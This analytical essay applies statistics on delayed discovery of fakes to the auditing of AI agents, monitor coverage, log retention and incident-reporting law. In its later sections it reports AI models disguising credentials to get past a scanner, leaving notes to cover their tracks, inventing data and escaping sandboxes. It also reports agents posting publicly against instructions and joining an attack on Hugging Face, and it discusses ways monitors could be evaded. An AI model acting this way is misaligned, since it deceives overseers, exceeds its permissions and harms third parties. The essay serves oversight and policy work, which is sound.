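Capture-recapture comes from wildlife research. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch carry marks.

Suppose one team searches an archive and finds 60 fake articles, and another team finds 50 by a different method. Twenty articles are on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 60, or one in three. If it also found one in three of all the fakes, the total is:

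60 × 50 / 20 = 150

The teams found 90 different articles between them, so about 60 remain.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an article no more or less likely to be on the other. Suppose instead that the archive contains 500 fakes, of which 100 are crude and 400 are well made. Each team has a 60% chance of finding any crude fake and a 1% chance of finding any well-made one. On average each team finds 64 fakes, and 36 are on both lists, nearly all of them crude. The estimate is then:

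64 × 64 / 36 = 114

The teams have found 92 different fakes and believe that 22 remain, but 408 actually do. The estimate can be this far off even if the teams shared no information, because the same fakes were easy for both to find.

Commercial text detectors would probably have this problem. The three that Epoch AI tested all did much better on plainly prompted text than on imitations of scientific writing. Two of them would agree closely on an archive containing both, which would make the search look almost complete. The estimate will instead be too high if one team searches mostly medical journals and the other mostly engineering journals, because their finds will overlap little.

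A third search gives some evidence about whether the lists are related, but it doesn't settle how many items all three missed. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) shows that very different hidden populations can fit the same lists equally well. One natural estimator of the total has an infinite expected squared error even if the items' chances of being found are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The paper proposes estimating only the observable population, the items whose chance of being on at least one list exceeds a chosen minimum. In the archive of 500, a minimum of 10% would include only the 100 crude fakes, and 114 would be a reasonable estimate of their number.

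### Planting fakes to test the searchers

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by planting fakes themselves. Suppose they add 50 to an archive without telling the reviewers, and the reviewers find 40 of them along with 120 fakes that other people made. If the reviewers caught the same share of both kinds, 80%, the archive originally held 150 fakes made by other people. Because the planted sample is small, the 80% is uncertain, and that uncertainty alone gives a range of about 135 to 180.

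The method depends on the planted fakes being about as hard to find as the fakes already present. A researcher who plants chatbot text with obvious errors will overestimate how often reviewers catch a careful forger. Realistic fakes are hard to make because researchers can copy only the kinds they already know about.

### Easy fakes and nearly undetectable ones

Real collections probably contain both fakes that readers catch quickly and fakes they hardly ever catch. Statisticians call this a mixture. Suppose 100 fakes go online together. Ninety are easy to catch, each with a 50% chance of being detected each day, and 10 are hard to catch, each with a 0.1% chance.

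| Age | Easy fakes left | Hard fakes left | Chance that a remaining fake is detected the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 90 | 10 | 45% |
| 7 days | 0.7 | 9.9 | 3.4% |
| 14 days | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.13% |
| 30 days | 0 | 9.7 | 0.10% |

The detection hazard for the group falls by a factor of 450 in a month because the easy fakes have already been found, although no individual fake has become harder to detect. The falling hazard among Wikipedia hoaxes may reflect a similar mix of easy and hard fakes, a loss of interest in old articles, or both. Sending editors back to old articles would help a lot if the cause is lost interest, but much less if the remaining hoaxes are hard to recognise.

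Mixtures also undermine reporting-delay correction. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) recommends fitting a standard curve if the delay is "known to be smooth and unimodal" (single-peaked). A mixture can have one peak in the first week and another years later. Someone who fits a single-peaked curve to the early discoveries will see a good fit and miss the later group.

### Why found items cannot bound the rest

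After 30 days, a researcher who collects only the found fakes in this example has about 90 cases, with an average delay of around two days. If the example had 10,000 undetectable fakes instead of the 10 hard ones, the researcher's collection would be nearly identical.

Let *q* be the share of all fakes that people find during the observation period. Adding enough undetectable fakes to halve *q* would not change the data, which include only the found fakes and their delays. Seaman and colleagues make the same point about deaths, where the share with delays short enough to observe could in theory be anywhere between 0 and 1. Collecting more found cases gives a more precise estimate of how long those cases take to find, but no information about *q*.

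A survival curve drawn only from found items makes it easy to overlook items that are never found, because the curve must reach zero when the last found item is detected. If the curve included every case, found or not, and leveled off at 10%, it would show that one in ten had remained undetected so far.

A researcher can bound the number of undetected fakes by thoroughly investigating a random sample of unflagged items. If a sample of 300 contains no fakes, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of the unflagged items are fake. In an archive of 2.5 million papers, that still allows for almost 25,000 fakes. The bound covers only fakes that the investigation could recognise. Checking the references or asking for the original data might be enough for a paper, but there may be no adequate check for a short story whose author denies using AI.

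### Which data allow a base rate

A base rate of delayed discovery has to count the items that nobody has found, and few of the field datasets allow that.

| Data | Is the full set known? | Base rate of delayed discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit accounts planted by the Zurich team | Yes, 34 | 38% still up after about four months |
| Exam scripts planted at Reading | Yes, 63 | 94% not flagged during marking |
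| Fake accounts that delivered bought engagement | Yes, from the purchase onwards | Only for time since the purchase |
| Amazon products with paid reviews | The products, but not which reviews were paid for | None for reviews |
| Papers with fabricated references | Only those the Columbia audit could recognise | At most 98.4%, for papers of mixed ages |
| Wikipedia hoaxes | No | None |
| Retractions, incident databases and press scandals | No | None |

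The planted accounts and scripts give the only clear base rates, and both are small samples made by researchers. They show that fakes can survive for a long time under realistic conditions, but the percentages don't transfer to other sites or other kinds of fakes. The Reddit figure measures how long accounts stayed up, which is only an indirect measure of detection.

The 1% of known Wikipedia hoaxes that lasted more than a year is only a minimum, and retraction delays don't provide even a minimum.

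The scientific literature offers the best chance of estimating a base rate from existing data. A team could take every paper from 2023 in which the Columbia audit found a fabricated reference and look for the earliest public comment, correction or retraction that mentioned it. Papers with none would be treated as censored cases, with more than two years of follow-up. The result would have a proper denominator, but it would apply only to papers with that flaw and would miss readers who noticed and told nobody.

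## What delayed discovery means for auditing agents after the fact

The delays measured for fake reviews, papers and accounts bear on AI agents only through an argument like this one:

1. People often discover fake content late.
2. An agent's unauthorised actions resemble fake content in the respects that cause the delay.
3. So people who review agents' records afterwards will often discover unauthorised actions late.

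There is good evidence that people find some fakes late, but it is imprecise to say this happens often. Wikipedia's editors flagged 92% of the site's known hoaxes within a day. A recurring pattern is that fakes that get past the first check tend to last for weeks or years. If agent misconduct follows the same pattern, a monitor would catch most of it quickly, and the rest would go undetected for much longer.

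Whether a discovery is late also depends on how fast the harm happens. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took less than 13 hours to gain administrator access across several groups of machines, so even a careful review of their logs the next morning would have come too late. An agent that invents a figure in a draft report does little harm until someone relies on the report, so an audit a week later might be soon enough.

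The resemblance between fakes and agent actions is the most doubtful step.

### Advantages that editors and platforms lack

A developer auditing an agent has a record of its commands and can have software read every run. An editor who receives a pitch from a stranger has only the text and an email address. The developer also knows that a machine issued the commands, so doesn't have to settle who the author was, which is still an open question for the Commonwealth prize story.

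Agents also still leave plenty of evidence. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current systems are relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour from human reviewers. He links to a case in which an OpenAI agent reached an external chatbot. Monitoring software flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, so most of the delay came after detection.

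Developers can search their archives on a larger scale than anyone has attempted for fake content. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, nearly 200 times the number of papers in the Columbia audit of fabricated references. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed. The company began the search in August at the earliest and published the result on 9 September.

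### Seven months in the archive

Anthropic needed that search because its July search had found three break-ins at outside organisations but missed a fourth. The company had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to search the records. The agent overlooked a set of test transcripts in which Claude also turned out to have had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, and found the fourth break-in, from January 2026.

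Detection therefore took between six and eight months. Anthropic had the transcript throughout, knew that its model had produced it, and had software that could recognise the problem. The delay occurred because Anthropic did not look in the right place, much as publishers left SCIgen papers on sale for years after a free test existed. This is a single incident, but it is the best evidence that holding the log does not guarantee that a developer will discover a problem early.

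The volume of logs makes such oversights likely. In March 2026 OpenAI said it had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. If the total was 20 million and each session took a person ten minutes to read, OpenAI would have needed about 4,000 full-time reviewers. Software therefore has to select what people see, and people won't see the problems it fails to flag.

Individual steps can also look harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. A scanner blocked its first attempt because it recognised a login credential, so the model disguised the credential to avoid detection. A reviewer who approves actions one at a time could miss this, but one who reads the whole session would find the model's explicit statement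 that it was getting round the scanner.

Other models have tried to hide what they did. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models left instructions for their future selves to cover their tracks after cheating, and that models tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. The oldest of the six incidents dated from October 2025 and became public in September 2026. OpenAI told Axios that it had lacked sufficient controls to catch such incidents, but the article doesn't give discovery dates, so those eleven months could be mostly detection latency or mostly reporting lag.

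Known cases can't show how good agents are at hiding, because an agent that hid successfully would not be among them. Mowshowitz makes this point in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* about models that escape their test environments. Most of the models known to have escaped did so to finish a task, then reported that they had finished it. A model that escaped for another reason might not report anything.

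The analogy therefore holds fairly well for delays caused by inattention, poor coverage or a failure to pass on a warning. It is weaker for delays that occur because a fake is hard to recognise, at least while agents continue to explain their actions in their logs.

### How much the monitors cover

In March, OpenAI described a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. The monitor read each coding session after the fact, including the agent's reasoning, and sent the more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes. That figure doesn't include any time people then took to understand the case or stop the agent.

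SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts in the first five months, many of them from staff testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level. At no more than one alert per 20,000 sessions, people could easily review every alert, but a low count is equally consistent with well-behaved agents and with a monitor that misses a lot.

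OpenAI's main evidence on missed cases was that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is weak evidence about subtle cases, because employees mostly notice conspicuous misbehaviour, which is also the easiest kind for a monitor to catch. From these two lists, the capture-recapture formula would estimate that the monitor missed nothing, even if the monitor and the employees had both missed subtle cases.

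Coverage was a bigger problem than these figures suggested. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks inside the company examining the system. They had access to its code and the monitor's instructions, and interviewed about a dozen staff. Constantin (2026) gives their estimates in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*.

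| Agent activity at OpenAI | Share within the monitor's reach |
|---|---|
| Internal coding sessions, OpenAI's own figure, March 2026 | 99.9% |
| Internal sessions of Codex, its coding agent, evaluators' estimate | 99.2% |
| All agent activity by its strongest models, evaluators' estimate | 75–94% |
| Training runs that use reinforcement learning, at the start of the review on 21 July | None |

The 99.9% figure was roughly right for coding sessions, but those were only part of what OpenAI's agents were doing. The monitor did not cover between 6% and 25% of the activity of OpenAI's strongest models, and making it more accurate would not have helped there. The first message on the agents' unofficial message board in May came from a training run, which the monitor did not cover. The evaluators also found several ways agents could have avoided or defeated the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed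 all those that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a broader system. It starts with activation probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal signals instead of its written output. An AI reviewer, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation follow, and then people respond. Presumably the checks that need little compute run on everything, and those that need more run only on what looks suspicious. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which closes the largest gap in the table for those models.

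Less is public about Anthropic's monitoring. In its internal risk report for August, the company argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

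The review was fairly light and relied only on the risk report, without any inspection of the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. If METR is right about why the risk is low, better models will increase the risk unless monitoring improves too.

Better models may also leave less informative logs. Auditors rely heavily on visible reasoning, the working notes a model writes before it answers or acts. A model that could control those notes could keep its intentions out of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of how far the model can control its reasoning and whether it can evade a monitor. The UK AI Security Institute separately evaluated how easy the model is to monitor.

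If models do become better at this, it will weaken one of the main reasons to expect agents to be easier to audit than fake content. An auditor may then have complete records of what an agent did but much poorer records of why.

### Logs that no longer exist

An audit also needs logs that still exist. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically (Article 12). Providers and the organisations that use such systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26).

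"High-risk" refers mainly to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so a general coding agent isn't covered just because it is powerful. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Training runs and pre-release tests, where several of the 2026 incidents began, would mostly fall outside the six-month rule.

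Suppose a company does keep its logs for 183 days and then deletes them. If the detection hazard is constant and the median delay is *m* days, the share of incidents whose logs still exist at discovery is:

1 − 2^(−183/m)

| Median delay | Logs still exist at discovery | Retention needed to keep 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 99% | 100 days |
| 100 days | 72% | 332 days |
| 600 days | 19% | About 5½ years |

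Nobody has measured the median time to discovery for agent incidents. The 100-day row is close to Glynn's figure for corrected papers with leftover chatbot phrases, and the 600-day row is close to some of the retraction figures. These published figures include the time journals took to act and exclude cases not yet discovered.

Assuming a constant hazard is also unrealistic, and a mixture of easy and hard cases would make the overall percentage misleading. If 90% of incidents have a median delay of 10 days and the other 10% have a median of 600 days, logs will still exist for about 92% of incidents at discovery, but practically all the lost logs will be from the hard cases, which an investigator would most want to study.

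The calculation assumes that someone will eventually discover the incident with or without the log, perhaps because a victim complains. When the log is the only evidence, deleting it ends any chance of discovery. In the 600-day row, people would then discover only 19% of incidents. The average delay in the company's records would be 88 days, compared with 866 if the logs were never deleted. A short retention period can therefore make a company look quick at finding problems.

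Anthropic's fourth incident involved a delay near this limit. The delay, from January to August, was between 182 and 242 days, so a strict 183-day deletion rule would almost certainly have erased the transcript before anyone looked.

Keeping everything for years also creates security and legal problems. Agents' logs can contain customers' data, employees' messages and working passwords, which makes a large archive attractive to thieves. European data protection law, which still applies alongside the AI Act, generally forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. A company could, for example, keep full transcripts for a year and a compact record of network connections and commands for much longer. The compact record would support a search like the first stage of Anthropic's, but investigators who found a suspicious match from three years ago would have no transcript to read.

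Keeping logs is also useless if the agent can edit them. Rein argues that companies should treat the systems that store and display logs as critical to security, and treat what an agent writes in those logs as untrusted. At a minimum, that would mean keeping a copy that the agent has no permission to change.

### Ways to shorten the delay or limit the damage

Six kinds of audit or safeguard address different parts of the problem, and some do nothing to make discovery faster.

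| Response | What it shortens, limits or measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Live review that can pause an agent | Detection latency and correction lag | Needless interruptions |
| Delay before irreversible actions | Harm done before detection | Slower work, and agents may bypass it |
| Random deep audits | Delays for common misconduct; can estimate how common it is | Poor at finding rare incidents |
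| New monitors on old logs | The longest delays | The harm has already happened |
| Planted test cases | The share of known kinds of misconduct that a monitor misses | Unknown kinds may differ |
| Outside searches | Delays caused by insiders not looking or not speaking up | Cost, access and confidentiality |

Live review comes closest to removing the delay. After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. However, a replay does not always reproduce the original misbehaviour, so a clean result can mean that the model did nothing wrong the second time.

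False alarms are more disruptive here than in a review queue, because each one stops somebody's work. With 20 million sessions in five months, a monitor that wrongly paused one in 1,000 would interrupt about 130 sessions a day. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its monitor cautious and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Users who see many false alarms may also start to approve everything. That would repeat the problem of June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff received a correct alert but let the test continue.

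Mowshowitz's objection is more basic: he welcomes monitoring as one layer of defence, but rejects it as a lasting answer to models that keep trying to get round their restrictions, because they will get better at evading them. This seems right as a criticism of relying on monitoring alone, but it isn't a reason to go without a monitor while researchers work on the models' motives.

Some harm is permanent even when people react quickly. OpenAI had told its long-running model to post the results of a public programming benchmark only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record-setting entries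 cited it.

A compulsory wait before publishing, deleting or paying would give the monitor time to work. One hour would have been more than enough in the case that software flagged in 15 minutes. But someone has to list the irreversible actions in advance, and an agent whose legitimate work involves hundreds of these actions a day would become very slow. The wait also works only if the agent can't get around it, and the model that posted on GitHub had already broken through a barrier meant to stop it.

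Delayed discovery is a reason to combine waiting periods with technical barriers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action, and considers reversible and irreversible threats separately. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, combines restricted environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

In a random deep audit, people or a costly AI system thoroughly examine a few randomly chosen runs, whether or not anything flagged them. These audits are more useful when misconduct is common. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's second message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a random sample of five of the 1,200 transcripts would have had a 99% chance of including an attacker. But a random audit of 1,000 of the 141,000 runs in Anthropic's July search would have had only about a 2% chance of finding any of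 its three incidents.

Companies could get more from a small audit by drawing a few runs from every project, so that the sample doesn't miss a small project where most agents are misbehaving because it is filled with runs from a large one where most behave well. Random audits raise a privacy objection, because reviewers may read the work of people whose agents did nothing wrong, without a flag to give them some reason to look. That is easier to justify for a company's own test runs than for its customers' conversations.

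Running a new monitor over old logs can expose incidents that the original monitor was not built to recognise. Anthropic's second search could have done this, but it found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but a method that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also similar, since all came from tests built by the same contractor with the same mistaken internet connection.

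A search of this kind can also start from people's reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using AI models to find failures that earlier testing had missed, based on how users respond. This could find problems that nobody thought to list, but only if a user noticed something. It would not have found the message board, where agents were talking mostly to one another.

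Neither method undoes the original harm, but both let the company warn victims, fix the weakness and correct its estimate of how often such incidents happen. Computing costs grow with the size of the archive, and searching old conversations for a purpose users did not expect makes privacy a greater concern.

Planted test cases help measure how much the monitor misses, which OpenAI's March figures don't show. If staff insert 50 realistic examples of misconduct and the monitor catches every one, the true miss rate for examples of that kind could still be as high as about 6%. If it catches all of 300, the limit falls to about 1%. OpenAI's October account includes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. OpenAI's Astra system card also describes a simulation of internal coding traffic, meant to predict how the model would misbehave in use.

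Recorded incidents are realistic, but they include only cases that somebody found, so a monitor tuned to catch them may be no better at catching the ones nobody has found. Staff who plant test cases need to keep them out of real incident counts and tell responders about the exercise soon enough that they don't shut down a working system.

People outside a company can find what insiders have no reason to look for. Two researchers found the German wiki by searching the public web, without access to OpenAI, though this method works only when agents leave traces in public. Anthropic's fourth incident came to light because METR was going to receive the transcripts, though METR had not yet read any of them. The prospect of an outside review seems to have led Anthropic to check its own records more thoroughly.

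Detailed outside audits are expensive. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI model usage in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, or about $300 for each of the about 1,300 transcripts it searched. At that price, searching the 9.2 million transcripts in the second stage of Anthropic's search would have cost nearly $3 billion. Outsiders can therefore examine a known incident closely or check a sample, but they can't replace the company's own monitoring.

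Outside access also exposes confidential code and personal data to more people. When evaluators examined OpenAI's monitoring, they had an escort on site and worked on company devices that never left the building. Such precautions protect the data but leave the company in control of what outsiders can examine, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face investigation.

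## Incident reporting deadlines that start at discovery

Laws on AI incidents give developers between 24 hours and 15 days to report, but the clock starts only when the company becomes aware of the incident. The time before an authority hears about it therefore has two parts:

Total delay = detection latency + reporting lag

A deadline that starts at discovery limits the reporting lag but not the detection latency. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January 2026, and its staff found it in August. Under a 15-day rule, Anthropic could have reported it up to 257 days after it happened and still been on time. A 72-hour rule would have moved that deadline up by only 12 days.

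### What the rules require

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Start of the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system on the EU market | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Serious incident involving one of the most powerful models | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
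| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident or, for the 24 hours, the risk |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred |

In the AI Act text published by Osborne Clarke, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it.

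The code of practice covers a separate duty under Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains how the two duties relate. Signing the code is voluntary, but METR (2026) notes that companies that decline, such as Meta, must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

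Counsel Stack reproduces the California statute. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the "reasonable belief" standard, but it dates from January, before the signing, so the final wording may differ. According to KPMG, Illinois has a similar law, which its emergency management agency administers.

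According to the Commission's draft guidance, as summarised in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), one purpose of Article 73 is to give authorities early warning. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident cannot give early warning of incidents the company hasn't noticed.

### Does Article 73 apply yet?

In July 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus (Regulation 2026/1744) amended the AI Act to postpone most of the rules for high-risk systems, in sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the same postponement.

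Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the list of postponed provisions does not include it. On the text alone, it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it probably has almost no practical effect before then. This is an inference from how the provisions fit together, and a regulator or court could read them differently.

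The amendment also changed who receives some reports. A company that develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it will generally report to the AI Office instead of national authorities.

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft almost two months late and took comments until 7 November. That month it still listed the guidance as in preparation, and it is unclear whether a final version has appeared since. Under the draft's broad interpretation of causation, a company would have to report a faulty medical analysis by its AI system even if the harm came only after a doctor had acted on it.

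### Who has to be aware?

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 defines when a company becomes aware of an incident or discovers it. This omission matters most when one team has seen a warning sign and its managers have not, as happened at OpenAI in May 2026. The next table shows when a report about the agents' first message board would have been due if a law had covered it.

| Whose awareness counts | Clock starts | Due under a 72-hour rule | Due under a 15-day rule |
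|---|---|---|---|
| Any employee | About 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| The on-call responders | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| The company, once it opens a security incident | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |

OpenAI's agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face on 11 July. Under a 15-day rule, an authority would have heard about the message board a month before that date if the deadline started when any employee knew about it, but possibly only after 11 July if it started when the responders knew. Whose knowledge starts the deadline makes more difference than cutting it from 15 days to three.

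Other laws have dealt with this problem in different ways. European guidance on data breaches treats an organisation as aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a breach has occurred, which allows a short investigation first. American health privacy rules are stricter and count a breach as discovered on the first day that any member of staff, other than the person who committed it, knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence.

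Under the stricter rule, a large company could face dozens of deadlines triggered by false leads, and an employee who sees an odd message on a server may not understand it. But starting the clock only when senior managers know favours companies where bad news is slow to reach them. A sensible compromise would be to start the clock when any employee has enough information to recognise a reportable incident, whether or not that employee passes it on. New York's "reasonable belief" standard partly does this, but it doesn't specify whose belief counts.

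Automated monitoring creates a similar problem. If software flags a break-in on Monday and nobody reads the alert until Friday, a company could plausibly say it discovered the break-in on Friday. That reading would give companies that understaff their review teams more time to report.

A manager may know about the harm but not whose agents caused it. By 17 July OpenAI knew that someone had broken into Hugging Face, but it did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July. The EU code's deadline runs from the later date, because it starts only when the developer is aware that its model was involved. Article 73's deadline probably does too, since an event is a serious incident under the Act only if an AI system led to the harm. This is fair to a company that could not have known, but gives more time to one that keeps poor records of what its agents do.

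### Which of the 2026 incidents required a report?

California said OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the escape fell outside the law because the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. That summary is slightly too narrow, because a critical safety incident can also involve a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls, even if no one is injured.

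This leaves some room to dispute the official answer. The law exempts deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was designed to elicit it. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, so the exemption may not cover agents that falsified records of their own actions. But to be reportable, the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and small, obvious tampering might not. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports, so the evidence of tampering was not yet public. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

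If the attack had been reportable and the reporting period had started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to tell the Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI told the public about the attack on 21 July, so the deadline would have made little difference to when the state learned of it. The deadline might have mattered more for the message board, which OpenAI first described publicly on 5 August.

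Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover the German wiki or the intrusions that Anthropic and Meta disclosed. New York's law was not in force for any of these incidents.

The position in the EU is less clear. Article 73 almost certainly did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were not part of a high-risk system on the EU market. The separate duty for general-purpose models might have required one. If the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code and OpenAI became aware of its role on 20 July, the report to the AI Office was due by 25 July.

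The Act exempts research and testing on a model before its release, which is an obstacle to this reading. OpenAI described the attackers as GPT-5.6 Sol "and an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. If so, the exemption would cover only the other model.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief from September 2026, says that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack. The Commission confirmed receiving a report about the German wiki. It is unclear when OpenAI sent either report or whether it thought the law required them. KQED reports that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, the company had also been in contact with law enforcement.

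Even if a report had been compulsory, the public would not necessarily have learned anything from it, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The state will publish only anonymised totals, and it lists the first set as due on 1 January 2027.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 as well, but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A discovery-based rule makes compliance hard to check, because a state that receives no reports cannot tell whether companies had no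 incidents, had not discovered them or were ignoring the law.

### The same incidents can seem to rise or fall

Late discovery also makes official incident counts misleading. Suppose 100 reportable incidents occur every year from 2027. Developers discover 60 in the year they occur and the other 40 the year after, and report each one promptly after discovering it. At the end of 2028, an authority could publish either of these tables.

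| Year | Counted by date of discovery | Counted by date of occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 60 | 100 |
| 2028 | 100 | 60 |

The number of incidents did not change, but they appear to have risen by 67% when counted by discovery date and fallen by 40% when counted by occurrence date. The count by occurrence becomes correct once the authority adds the incidents discovered late to the 2028 total, but the count by discovery will always show the false rise.

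California's report is likely to resemble the left-hand column, because the law requires the Office of Emergency Services to cover incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. If a developer finds several old incidents in one search, the report could show an apparent surge in the year of the search.

Public databases have the same problem. Abraham and colleagues point out that the databases' counts also depend on how widely companies have deployed a technology and how much the media cover it. Their ICML 2026 paper borrows a method from epidemic surveillance that divides the history of a type of incident into six phases. They applied it to self-driving car incidents in the news-based AI Incident Database and compared the result with California's mandatory collision reports.

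The two sources agreed on the phase about as often as chance would predict. The measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, was 0.062, and it is calculated as:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If chance would produce 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.062 means the sources agreed about 44% of the time.

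This is a warning against using database counts to judge whether a type of incident is becoming more common. The mismatch could have come from reporting lag or from uneven media attention. Experts who read the same data did better than the statistics at finding when the pattern changed.

Self-driving car incidents should be fairly easy to detect, because somebody usually notices a collision at once. An agent's unauthorised action may leave no trace outside a company's own logs, so a database built on news reports would probably do even worse with agents.

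There is no compulsory reporting of deepfakes to compare with. Abraham and colleagues found that the measured risk rose in March 2022 and stayed above its earlier level for 43 months. Greater media interest in deepfakes could have caused this. Reporting lag is unlikely to have done so, since it makes the most recent months look too low.

### Better records of each incident

The easiest reform would be to record both the date an incident occurred and the date the company discovered it. SB 53 requires the state's reporting form to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, but it does not require the date of discovery.

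If every developer met the 15-day deadline, the state could estimate the discovery date from the day the report arrived, with an error of at most 15 days. But it can't use that estimate to check whether developers are meeting the deadline. If it knew the discovery date, it could check compliance and measure detection latency, at least for the incidents that companies find.

A single discovery date would still be open to dispute, as the OpenAI case shows. A better form would have separate fields for when an employee or monitoring tool first detected a possible incident, when staff confirmed it, and who found it. Companies may object that these details could help someone sue them. The state could keep the dates of individual incidents confidential and publish only medians and ranges, though this would be difficult with so few developers and incidents.

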